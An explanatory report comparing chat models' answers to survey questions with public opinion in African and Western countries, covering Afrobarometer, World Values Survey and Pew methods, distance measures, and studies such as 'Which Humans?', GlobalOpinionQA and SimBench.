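# Whose values chat models reflect where African and Western publics disagree

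## What African surveys measure and where the answers differ from Western ones

A chat model is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People sometimes ask these programs questions on which societies disagree, such as whether homosexuality is wrong or whether China is a good partner. Any answer will be closer to the views of some publics than others. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to find out which publics by giving models survey questions and comparing the results with what people in different countries told interviewers.

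Africa is a hard test for comparisons between chat models' answers and public opinion. African publics often answer survey questions differently from those in North America and western Europe, they differ a good deal among themselves, and African languages make up very little of the text models learn from. The comparisons also depend on the quality of the survey data, and surveys of African opinion vary a lot in whom they reach and how.

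### How the surveys work

The fullest record of African opinion comes from Afrobarometer, a network of research organisations that has run ten rounds of surveys since 1999. In Round 10, the latest complete one, its national partners conducted 50,961 interviews in 38 countries during 2024 and 2025 (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026, *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies*). Interviewers question respondents face to face, in the language the respondent chooses, and enter the answers on a tablet. An interview usually lasts about an hour (Afrobarometer, *Surveys and methods*). Respondents in 35 countries named more than 800 African home languages in the 2011–2013 round. Interviewers worked in 118 languages for Round 9, according to MyJoyOnline's *Afrobarometer concludes Round 9 (R9) survey fieldwork*.

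Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting* describes how the network picks its respondents. Planners first divide a country by province and into urban and rural areas, which lowers the risk of missing a distinctive ethnic or language group. Within those divisions they draw small areas at random, giving populous areas a larger chance, and then pick a random starting point in each. The interviewer selects a household at random and one adult in it, alternating between men and women, until the area has supplied eight interviews. A country's sample is usually 1,200 or 2,400 adults.

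Samples of 1,200 and 2,400 people give margins of error of 2.8 and 2.0 percentage points. The standard formula for a share near one half is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), where n is the number of respondents. So if 60% of 1,200 Ghanaians favour something, the share among all Ghanaian adults is very probably between 57% and 63%. Doubling the sample reduces the error by only about 30%, because the error shrinks with the square root of n. The margin covers only chance differences between the sample and the population, so it would be just as small if half the respondents had misunderstood the question.

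Afrobarometer surveys only African countries, so researchers who want to compare African and Western answers to the same question have mostly used the World Values Survey (WVS), an international project that has repeated a long questionnaire about values since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, includes 97,220 interviews from 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Four of the 66 are in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The final update, in April 2024, added India and Uzbekistan but no more African countries, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. By contrast, Round 10 of Afrobarometer covers 35 sub-Saharan countries, by the network's own regional grouping.

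The WVS also has a coarser language rule, which requires national teams to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. This suits the Netherlands, but in a country with hundreds of languages it leaves many people answering in their second or third. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. *Tracking the Pulse of the People* reports that South Africa, which was absent from the seventh wave, has taken part in the eighth with a sample roughly three times the usual size.

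Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, is the other source of identically worded questions. Its spring 2026 survey reached 45,658 people in 37 countries, four of them in sub-Saharan Africa (Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa). Pew is more up to date than the WVS but asks fewer questions, and its survey methods vary by country. For its 2025 survey on morals, it surveyed people face to face in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, by telephone in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, and through an online panel in the United States (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, 2026).

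English is an official language in all four of Pew's sub-Saharan countries, and none of the four in the WVS is French- or Portuguese-speaking. A study that uses either dataset to compare a model with "African" opinion therefore covers only a particular part of the continent.

### Eight questions that Pew asked on both continents

The figures below give the percentage of adults who chose the answer named in the first column. Pew Research Center offered three answers to the five moral questions: morally unacceptable, morally acceptable, or not a moral issue. American respondents saw "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable". That survey did not include Ghana. The religion question reads "How important is religion in your life?", and its figures come from Pew's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025). The two questions on China come from *Views of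 China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026).

| Question and answer | Source and survey year | Ghana | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | US | UK | France | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality: morally unacceptable | Evans and colleagues, 2025 | – | 80 | 96 | 49 | 39 | 16 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Having an abortion: morally unacceptable | same, 2025 | – | 81 | 86 | 65 | 47 | 20 | 11 | 15 | 5 |
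| Getting a divorce: morally unacceptable | same, 2025 | – | 30 | 55 | 38 | 23 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Using contraceptives: morally unacceptable | same, 2025 | – | 28 | 47 | 27 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Married people having an affair: morally unacceptable | same, 2025 | – | 70 | 83 | 69 | 90 | 81 | 53 | 55 | 77 |
| Religion in your life: very important | Pew Research Center, 2024 | 84 | 92 | 82 | 73 | 38 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 7 |
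| Opinion of China: very or somewhat favourable | Silver and colleagues, 2026 | 64 | 76 | 78 | 52 | 27 | 46 | 36 | 33 | 27 |
| Chinese government: respects its people's personal freedoms | same, 2026 | 67 | 62 | 71 | 54 | 13 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

African and Western publics differ most clearly on religion. The lowest African figure, 73% in South Africa, is nearly double the highest Western one, in the United States. Abortion also divides them, but the gap between the closest countries is smaller, with 65% of South Africans and 47% of Americans calling it wrong.

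African and Western publics do not divide cleanly on homosexuality. Nigeria and Sweden are at opposite ends, with 96% and 5% disapproving. But South Africa is ten points from the United States, while the United States is 34 points from Germany. "The Western view" on this question therefore depends on which Western country is meant.

Views on extramarital affairs don't follow this pattern. Americans condemn affairs most, Nigerians and the British come next with almost the same share, and Kenyans and South Africans fall between the Swedes and the Germans. In all 25 countries surveyed, at least half of adults call affairs unacceptable. There is looser agreement on contraception. Far more Nigerians than Germans object to it, but objectors aren't a majority in any of these countries. Only in Nigeria does a majority object to divorce. A model that answered every moral question conservatively whenever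 someone mentioned Kenya would misrepresent Kenyan opinion on divorce and contraception.

The last row also has a wide gap, with 71% in Nigeria and 6% in Sweden, but the question is of a different kind from those on religion and morals. Respondents are the authority on how important religion is in their own lives, whereas whether a government respects its people's freedoms is partly a matter of fact, on which courts, journalists and human rights organisations have gathered evidence. A model that answers as most Swedes do may have learned a Western attitude, or it may have learned about censorship in China, and we can't tell which by comparing percentages. Many questions in opinion surveys mix attitude and fact in this way.

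*Popular perceptions of Russia lag, even as its influence grows across Africa* (Ghambi, Torsu and Logan, 2026) found that Round 10 respondents who thought well of one foreign power tended to think well of the others too, so the China rows shouldn't be read as hostility to the West. On average across the 38 countries, 62% called China's economic and political influence positive, 52% said the same of the United States, and 50% of the European Union. Among those who had heard of the war in Ukraine, 72% wanted their own country to stay neutral.

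Small changes in wording can produce differences as large as those between countries, so the table includes only questions that Pew asked in the same or nearly the same words. In 2019, Pew asked whether society should accept homosexuality, and 54% of South Africans, 14% of Kenyans and 86% of the French said yes, according to figures reprinted in Axios' *How views on homosexuality vary around the world* (2020). The South African share had risen by 21 points since 2002, according to Pew Research Center (2020). The 49% of South Africans who called homosexuality morally unacceptable in 2025 were answering a different question, so the two results don't show that South Africans changed their minds or contradicted themselves. A churchgoer can believe that an act is sinful and also that society should leave people alone.

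Public opinion sometimes changes quickly. The share of Kenyans who called divorce morally unacceptable fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, the largest change on divorce in any of the 22 countries that Pew surveyed both times. Because language models learn from text that accumulated over decades, a model could describe Kenyan opinion as it was in 2013 and be wrong about it now.

### Differences among African publics

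An African average can hide large differences between countries, as the Round 10 question on Russia's influence shows. The average across 38 countries is 36% positive, but the figure is 88% in Mali, where Russian military contractors have operated, and 13% in Botswana. It is 60% in Cameroon and 55% in Guinea-Bissau and Côte d'Ivoire. Among Pew's four countries, South Africa is highest at 40%, followed by Nigeria (31%), Ghana (26%) and Kenya (25%). These four publics are the best surveyed on the continent, but all fall in the middle or lower part of the range, so a researcher with data only from them would miss opinion like Mali's.

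Countries differ less on questions about government, and the majorities are clearer. Malephane and colleagues report that 74% of respondents, on average, want to choose their leaders through regular, open and honest elections. Support ranges from 55% in Angola and Comoros to 88% in Tanzania and the Gambia. Even more respondents (79%) reject one-man rule, and Tunisia (48%) is the only country without a majority. But support for having many parties varies widely, from 80% in Botswana to 32% in Lesotho. A model that had learned that Africans support multiparty democracy would be right on average but wrong about Lesotho, Mali, Tunisia and Senegal.

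Opinion can differ as much within countries as between them. Pew Research Center's *Views of China by age* (2026) reports that 59% of South Africans aged 18 to 34 have a favourable view of China, compared with 40% of those aged 50 and over. The older group is closer to the British average of 46% than to younger South Africans. In Nigeria, 88% of women and 76% of men say religion is very important to them. In Round 10, support for elections falls with poverty, from 79% among people who never went without food, water, medical care, cooking fuel or a cash income in the past year to 71% among those who went without most often. Support hardly differs between men and women or between town and country.

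Some categories also mean different things in different places. A majority of religiously unaffiliated South Africans object to abortion on moral grounds, compared with about one in ten or fewer of the unaffiliated in Europe, and 35% of unaffiliated South Africans pray every day. An instruction such as "answer as a non-religious South African" would mislead a model that had learned what "non-religious" implies from European or American text.

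### What the surveys miss

For most countries in the table, the African figures come from face-to-face interviews and the Western figures from telephone or online surveys. People tend to give socially acceptable answers more readily to an interviewer than to a web form, and in Kenya and Nigeria, where the law punishes gay sex, an accepting answer on homosexuality may also feel risky. This could explain part of the gap between the 96% of Nigerians and the 39% of Americans who call homosexuality unacceptable. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) advises caution in comparing results across interview modes. But interview mode can hardly explain most of the gap, because South Africans also answered face to face and only 49% of them called homosexuality unacceptable.

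Afrobarometer (2024), in a presentation on the difficulties it faces, reported that some respondents suspect the interviewer works for the government. It associated this problem with autocratic countries and those that have recently emerged from autocracy or war. Such suspicion is likely to distort answers about presidents, elections and soldiers more than answers about divorce, and to push them toward the official line. Mali has had repeated coups and its rulers rely on Russian help, so some of its 88% may reflect caution, though the percentages don't show how much.

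Afrobarometer also leaves out residents of prisons, hospitals, nursing homes and student dormitories, and sometimes whole districts where there is fighting. For Round 10, the authorities in Niger refused permission for a survey, and insecurity in much of Burkina Faso allowed only a limited one. The Central African Republic has never been included because it lacks a usable sampling frame and does not meet the network's standard of political openness. Ghambi and colleagues point out that Russia is heavily involved in all three countries, so the average for Russia's standing in Africa omits three of the countries where the question matters most.

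Translation introduces a subtler error, which gets worse as the number of languages grows. A phrase like "morally unacceptable" needs an equivalent in Hausa, Luo and Zulu. If the Hausa phrase is slightly stronger than the English one, the difference in wording will look like a difference in opinion. Afrobarometer interviews people in their preferred language, which reduces misunderstanding during the interview but means that more translations have to match.

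Afrobarometer weights all countries equally in its continental averages, so Seychelles, with little more than a hundred thousand people, counts as much as Nigeria, with over two hundred million. The averages therefore describe the average country rather than the average African. Many respondents also have no opinion, and excluding them can change the results considerably. When asked about Russia's influence, 42% declined to call it either positive or negative. Excluding them raises the "positive" share from 36% to 61%, since 36 / (36 + 23) = 0.61. In Botswana, 67% said they did not know or refused to answer, so only a third of respondents gave an opinion. A researcher who forces a model to choose between "positive" and "negative" excludes the most common response in Botswana.

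### How a chat model comes to give an opinion

A chat model has no upbringing or religion and never votes, but it gives opinions on divorce because of how companies train it.

In the first stage the program learns to predict text. It receives the beginning of a passage, such as "The capital of Kenya is", and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then compares these probabilities with the passage's real continuation and slightly adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers so that "Nairobi" becomes more probable next time. After trillions of such steps the program can plausibly continue almost any text, including arguments about marriage and religion, because people write a great many of them. What it learns about these subjects depends on who wrote the text, in which language and how often. English dominates the data, and people with little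 internet access contribute little. A farmer in rural Malawi may have firm views on inheritance, but they are probably absent from the data unless a journalist or an anthropologist wrote them down.

This stage produces a text predictor that does not yet behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, as an exam paper would. The company therefore adds further training, often called instruction tuning. Employees or contractors write examples of good answers, and the program learns to imitate them. In a common next step, human raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chat model to produce answers that the second program scores highly. Some companies also have models grade answers against written principles.

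This later training can change a model's opinions without anyone intending it to. Suppose a company's guidelines tell raters to mark down answers that demean people for their sexuality. The rule is about courtesy and harm, but it would probably also make the model less likely to say that homosexuality is morally unacceptable, which is what four out of five Kenyans told Pew. A rule in favour of balance may instead make the model describe several views and commit to none. Neither stage of training uses a representative sample of any country's people, and neither is designed to reproduce a particular public's survey results.

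Researchers typically give a model a survey question with its answer options, then either read the probability it assigns to each option or ask the question a hundred times and count the answers. Repeated asking can produce different answers because a chat model usually has some randomness in its choice of words. Both methods give a split, such as 40/40/20, that researchers can compare with a national one. A national split of 70/20/10 means that seventy people in a hundred hold one view, and may hold it all their lives, while the model's split describes how one program's answers vary from run to run. The comparison is still useful because it shows which answers a user is likely to get.

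A model's answer depends heavily on the prompt, the text the researcher types in. If the prompt names no country or group, the model gives its default answer, and early comparisons found default answers closer to those of Western publics than to those of African ones. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as if it were, for example, a 40-year-old Kenyan woman. A forecasting prompt asks what percentage of Kenyans would choose each answer. A model might forecast Kenyan answers well and still give an answer typical of Swedes by default.

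### Measuring the distance between a model and a public

Researchers need a single number for how far apart two splits are. One common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

TV = ½ × ( |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … )

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the public that chose each answer, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the model's shares. For example, on a question with three answers, the public might split 70/20/10 and the model 40/40/20.

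| Answer | Public | Model | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally unacceptable | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Morally acceptable | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Not a moral issue | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Half of 0.60 is 0.30, which means that 30 of every 100 model answers would have to change to match the public's: 20 from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" and 10 from "not a moral issue" to "unacceptable". Halving the sum corrects for counting each changed answer twice, once in the category it leaves and once in the category it joins. A distance of 0 means that the two splits are identical, and 1 means that they have no answer in common.

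The same calculation gives the distance between two publics. In Kenya, 76% of respondents view China favourably, 20% view it unfavourably and 4% gave no answer. In the United States, the figures are 27%, 71% and 2%. The differences are 0.49, 0.51 and 0.02, which add up to 1.02, and the distance is half of that, 0.51. When there are only two categories, the distance is the difference between the two publics' percentages in either category. On whether homosexuality is morally unacceptable or not, South Africa is 0.10 from the United States and 0.47 from Nigeria.

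Those distances give a scale for judging models. A distance of 0.30 between a model and the Kenyan public on one question is far too large to be sampling error, since a well-drawn sample of 1,200 rarely misses by more than three points on any one answer. A difference of 0.02 between two models on a single question could easily be noise.

The measure ignores the order of the answers, so a model's replacing "very favourable" with "somewhat favourable" counts the same as replacing it with "very unfavourable". It also does not show the direction of a difference. A model at a distance of 0.30 from Kenya could be either more permissive or stricter than Kenyan respondents.

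A model that always gives the same answer, as chat models often nearly do, cannot come close to an evenly divided public, whichever answer it gives. When answers about homosexuality are grouped into "morally unacceptable" and everything else, a model that always answers "unacceptable" has a distance of 0.04 from Nigeria but 0.51 from South Africa. A model that never gives that answer comes within 0.05 of Germany and Sweden, but its distance from South Africa is still 0.49.

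## The study "Which Humans?" and the comparisons that followed

In the early 2020s, papers on language models often reported that a model had answered a psychological test much as "humans" do. Atari, Xue and colleagues objected in *Which Humans?* (2023) that people around the world answer such tests very differently, so a model that resembles "humans" must resemble some more than others. One of the five researchers, Joseph Henrich, had helped coin the label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) in 2010 for the populations that psychologists study most, which are unusual by world standards.

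Atari and colleagues put the questions from the seventh wave of the WVS to a model they call simply GPT, through OpenAI's API. They collected 1,000 answers to each question, about as many as the survey collects in a country. After cleaning the data, they compared GPT with 94,278 people from 65 nations on 262 variables. GPT was closest overall to the United States and Uruguay, and then to Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

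The seventh wave covers Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia as well as its four sub-Saharan countries. The paper's text describes the position of only one of these eight, Ethiopia. For the rest of the continent, the argument relies on a general trend.

### The correlation of −.70

The researchers measured that trend in two steps. First, they calculated the correlation between each country's average answers and GPT's across the variables, and used it as the country's score for similarity to GPT. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall together in exact proportion, and near 0 when high values in one tend to go with neither high nor low values in the other.

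"Which Humans?" then compared these scores with each country's cultural distance from the United States, using a 2020 index by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues that was available for 49 of the nations. The more culturally distant a country was from the United States, the less GPT resembled it, with a correlation of −.70. Squaring the correlation gives 0.49, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in how closely GPT resembled each country.

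The two measurements are not fully independent, because Muthukrishna's index comes from earlier waves of the same survey. If GPT's answers are close to American ones, countries that differ from the United States in the WVS will tend to differ from GPT too. Indicators from outside the survey give firmer support. A country's similarity to GPT correlated with its score on the United Nations' Human Development Index (.85), the logarithm of its economic output per person (.85), and the share of its population that uses the internet (.69).

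A correlation also ignores the overall level of the answers. If GPT rated every item two points higher than Kenyans did, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. The scores show whether GPT and a country rank things similarly, but could miss a uniform difference in how strongly the two approve.

Two smaller experiments measured things other than opinions. In one, GPT was given three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picked the two most closely related. It tended to pair things of the same kind (hair and beard) rather than things people use together (hair and shampoo), much as Dutch, Finnish, Swedish and Irish participants do. In the other, GPT listed ways "an average person" might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly offered personal traits, as people in WEIRD societies do, whereas people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles.

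### GlobalOpinionQA and the cultural map

Three months earlier, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had compared one of the company's own models with public opinion in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They assembled 2,556 survey questions, 2,203 from Pew and 353 from the WVS, into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. They then compared the probability the model assigned to each answer with the share of each country's respondents who chose it. By default, the model's answers were closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. The paper shows its African results only on a world map, without figures, so we can't tell how far the model was from Kenya or Nigeria.

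Anthropic had trained this model mostly on English text, and the people who rated its answers were mainly North Americans. The company had also written principles encouraging the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but these don't seem to have outweighed the influence of the text and the raters.

Durmus and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers by asking how someone from Russia would respond. The answers became more like Russian ones overall but sometimes exaggerated Russian views. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, while the model gave that answer 74% of the time. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

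*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) names more African countries. It placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, created by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which plots each country as a single point based on its answers to ten survey questions. The questions cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities, and the qualities children should learn.

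The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of minorities, gender equality and protection of the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. Traditional societies put more weight on religion, family and authority, while secular ones more readily accept divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The axes come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers on which respondents differ most. The two axes account for 39% of the variation in the answers, so two countries can be close on the map and still disagree on many questions.

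Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as "an average human being" and then measured the straight-line distance between the model's point and each country's:

d = √( (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² )

The table gives the three nearest and three farthest countries for four of the five models.

| Model | Nearest countries (distance) | Farthest countries (distance) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58), Denmark (0.74) | Jordan (5.14), Libya (5.04), Ghana (4.99) |
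| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97), New Zealand (0.98) | Jordan (4.19), Moldova (4.17), Tunisia (4.11) |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28), Iceland (0.31) | Jordan (4.34), Libya (4.22), Tunisia (4.16) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21), Netherlands (0.45) | Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00), Ghana (3.95) |

The three countries farthest from each model include at least one in Africa, though Jordan is always farther still. On these ten questions, the models looked more northern European than American, and the United States is not among the three nearest countries for any of them.

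The African data are patchy. The study drew on surveys from 2005 to 2022. Ghana did not take part in the latest wave, so its position on the map must reflect opinion from before 2017. Egypt is missing because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. The map also places countries as different as Ghana and Jordan in a single "African-Islamic" region.

Naming a country in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to that country's on average, but not for every country. For GPT-4o, it reduced the mean distance from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. When told to respond as a Libyan, GPT-3.5-turbo refused to answer the question on homosexuality in all ten wordings of the prompt.

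### What newer models do

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with all 66 countries and territories in the WVS on 144 questions in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. Unlike total variation distance, their measure takes the order of the answers into account. They calculate the smallest average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale for the model's distribution to match the public's, divide it by the largest possible number of steps, and subtract the result from 1. On a four-point question where the public unanimously answers "very important", a model that always answers "somewhat important" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all important" scores 0.

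GPT-5 had the highest average score across countries, at 0.86. All eight models did relatively well on the United States, Canada and Chile, and relatively badly on Egypt, Libya, Bangladesh and Myanmar. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, so its answers were about twice as far from Egyptian answers as from American ones (0.214 against 0.103). Its six lowest scores were all for countries outside sub-Saharan Africa: Egypt, Libya, Jordan, Bangladesh, Myanmar and China, where the model was made.

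Some publics' answers are so lopsided that they are far from any moderate set of answers. To account for this, Liu and colleagues also measured each country's distance from the average answers of all countries. Egypt and Libya were still farther from DeepSeek-R1 than from this world average, so their unusual opinions don't fully explain their distance from the model.

Liu and colleagues found that switching the prompt from English to a country's own language brought the answers closer to that country's in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. GPT-5's score for Russia, for example, rose from 0.886 to 0.910. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Durmus and colleagues, who looked at which country the model resembled most. A model can move toward Russia while remaining closer to the United States. Durmus and colleagues also read probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues had the models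 write out percentages.

The gains were smallest in Spanish, which many countries share. Asking in Spanish slightly lowered GPT-5's score for Uruguay, and the researchers suspect that it draws out the average opinion of Spanish speakers. The same could happen with Arabic, French or English in Africa, but none of the ten countries tested is African. The researchers tested only countries that the WVS had surveyed in a single language. By their own list, Kenya (Swahili) and Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia (all Arabic) qualified.

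In *Whose Values Prevail?*, a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) measured each of the five components of WEIRD separately for 64 countries and territories, using, for example, years of schooling for "Educated" and income per person for "Rich". They then compared each country's answers to 47 WVS questions with those of GPT-3.5 Instruct. They chose this older model because newer ones gave extreme probabilities and refused more often, so their result may not hold for current models.

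When Qi and colleagues tested the five components separately, each was associated with closer resemblance to the model. But rich countries also tend to be better schooled and more democratic, so the researchers entered all five into one regression, which estimates the contribution of each while holding the others constant. Only "Rich" (a standardised coefficient of −0.47, where negative means a smaller distance from the model) and "Western" (−0.32) remained significant, and "Western" only just (p = .047). The model also matched Russia and the main East Asian societies fairly well when it answered as a person from those places. These results fit Atari and colleagues' finding that development indicators tracked resemblance more closely than cultural distance did. The apparent distance from Africa may therefore be largely a distance from poorer countries, but the WVS includes so few African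 countries that the two are hard to separate.

It is less clear why wealth matters. The usual explanation is that rich societies produce most of the training text. Qi and colleagues found that a country's number of internet users did not predict resemblance, while its internet freedom explained part of the effect of wealth. The human ratings used in later training could explain some of the rest, but companies publish little about them.

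*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) is the most recent replication of the cultural map. It tested 12 models in English, from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. The ten that could be placed on the map were all on the self-expression side, including three Chinese Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was closer to the centre than GPT-4o. The other two refused too many questions to be placed. One of them, AceGPT, was built for Arabic speakers and would not answer the question on national pride.

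### Whether the default answers are anyone's values

Most of these studies asked models how other people would answer, rather than for the models' own opinions. Tao and colleagues, like Nguyen and Ahmad, asked for the answers of an average human being, and Qi and colleagues asked for those of an average person in an unnamed country. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages based on "how humans may respond", which is close to asking for a forecast of the whole world's answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) gives newer models country-specific prompts about Kenya, Egypt and Morocco.

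The wording changes what the result means. Nguyen and Ahmad report that GPT-4o and three other models always rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10. Many people hold that opinion, but it is wrong as a description of the average human being, as Pew's figures for Nigeria and even the United States show. A company could want its model to keep giving that score as its own opinion while correcting how it describes the average person.

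The answer of 10 also suggests that the models reflect a liberal subgroup of Americans rather than Americans as a whole. Durmus and colleagues cite earlier research that found models closer to left-leaning Americans than to others, and their own data support this. About 31% of Americans called sex between unmarried adults unacceptable, but their model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans chose the economy, but the model gave that answer a probability of 1.4%.

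This objection is right about who the models resemble on sexual morality, but that resemblance doesn't make them any closer to African publics. A model that answers like a liberal American is farther from the average Nigerian than one that answers like the average American. The objection does change the description of the problem, because such a model also misrepresents tens of millions of Americans. Opinion also varies within African countries. Half of South Africans don't call homosexuality unacceptable, and a model may be quite close to young graduates in Cape Town or Nairobi. The main comparisons in all these studies use national figures, which can't show this, but the WVS records age and education, so researchers could check.

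A model can be closer to the United States than to any other country and still be far from it. Atari and colleagues found that GPT was an outlier from every human population on two of the main dimensions along which the survey answers varied. Qi and colleagues cite a study that concluded that models have their own response patterns, which match no group. The strongest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues. For three of their eight models, including DeepSeek-V3, the plain average of all countries' answers was at least as close to every country, including the United States, as the model was.

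*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that when models played a "typical person", their answers fell in the map's Catholic European zone and varied much less than real respondents' answers. A model's default profile may therefore reflect its simplified picture of the United States more than it reflects Americans.

These findings show that a model does not have "American values" in the way an American does, but its answers are still closer to some countries' answers than to others'. For a user in Addis Ababa, it matters more that the answers are unusually far from Ethiopian ones than that they don't exactly match American ones.

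A questionnaire can make a chat model state a position that a user would never see. Few people ask a model to rate abortion from 1 to 10. Tao and colleagues told the models to reply with a number and no reasons, and Durmus and colleagues began the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to choosing one of the options. When Durmus and colleagues let the same model write freely about sex outside marriage, it chose "Depends on the situation" and added that, as an AI system, it does not make moral judgments.

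The models' positions also change with how they are asked. Nguyen and Ahmad rewrote the instructions in friendly and combative tones, and one model, Mistral-7B, moved 2.4 units on the map. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. To measure this noise, the researchers added the spread of a model's answers across repeated runs to the spread across rewordings, then divided the sum by the spread between the 12 models' average answers. The noise was larger than the differences between models in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

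That is a good reason to ignore fine distinctions, such as whether GPT-4o is closer to Finland (0.20) or the Netherlands (0.45), but a weaker reason to doubt the broad pattern. The 42% concerns differences between models, not between models and countries. The largest shift caused by a change of tone was 2.4 units, well short of the 3.95 units between GPT-4o and Ghana. On average, changes of tone pushed the models further toward self-expression and secular values.

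Some evidence suggests that the leaning persists when models can explain their answers. When asked whether it is a good idea to ban Muslim women from wearing headscarves in public places, the model tested by Durmus and colleagues said it was a bad idea, citing freedom of religion. It called equal rights for women very important and "an important marker of a progressive society". Many Africans would agree with both answers, but the model justified the second in the vocabulary of Western liberalism. These are only a few examples, and the prompts still listed answer options. Tao and colleagues worry that such leanings could show up in emails and social media posts that people write with a model's help, but they warn that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves in everyday use.

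## Predicting answers to the Afrobarometer

A model's default answers don't show how well it can predict the views of a named public. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions with 45 language models and 20 datasets, including Afrobarometer's Round 9. That round covers 39 African countries, far more than the WVS does.

The African part uses 213 questions, with an average of about 52,900 responses each. One asks whether the respondent's country will be more or less democratic in five years. The options are five answers from "much less democratic" to "much more democratic", plus "refused" and "don't know". The model has to forecast those last two as well, which is fair because many people have no opinion on some survey questions, such as those about Russia's influence.

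The instruction combines a persona prompt with a forecasting prompt. It first tells the model that it is a group of people who share certain characteristics, then asks what percentage of the group would choose each option, in whole numbers that add up to 100.

All the questions in SimBench are in English, whatever language the interviews were in. Hu and colleagues wanted to measure how well models predict a public's answers without also measuring how well they read Hausa or Amharic. SimBench therefore can't be used to test whether models would predict Hausa speakers' answers better if the questions were in Hausa.

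### How the score works

SimBench starts from the total variation distance and compares the model's forecast with the crudest possible guess, an even split between the options:

S = 100 × ( 1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U) )

P is the public's split, Q is the model's forecast and U is the even split. A perfect forecast scores 100 and an even split scores 0. A forecast farther from the public's split than an even split gets a negative score.

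Take again the public that splits 70/20/10 and the model that answers 40/40/20. The distance between them is 0.30. An even split gives each of the three answers one third, so its distance from the public is:

TV(P, U) = ½ × ( |0.70 − 0.33| + |0.20 − 0.33| + |0.10 − 0.33| ) ≈ 0.37

The score is 100 × (1 − 0.30 / 0.367), or about 18. This means the model's error is about 18% lower than that of an uninformed guess.

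This formula breaks down when the public is almost evenly divided. If the true split is 34/33/33, the even split misses by less than 0.01, and a model that misses by only 0.03 would score −350. If the true split is exactly even, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore use one constant for every question in a dataset, dividing by the even split's average distance across that dataset. With a constant of 0.335, the average for the benchmark's general-population questions, the forecast that missed by 0.03 would score 91, and the 40/40/20 forecast would drop from 18 to about 10.

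### Scores for African and other publics

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had the highest overall score, 40.8. Its forecasts were on average 0.191 away from the real answers, compared with 0.348 for an even split. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero.

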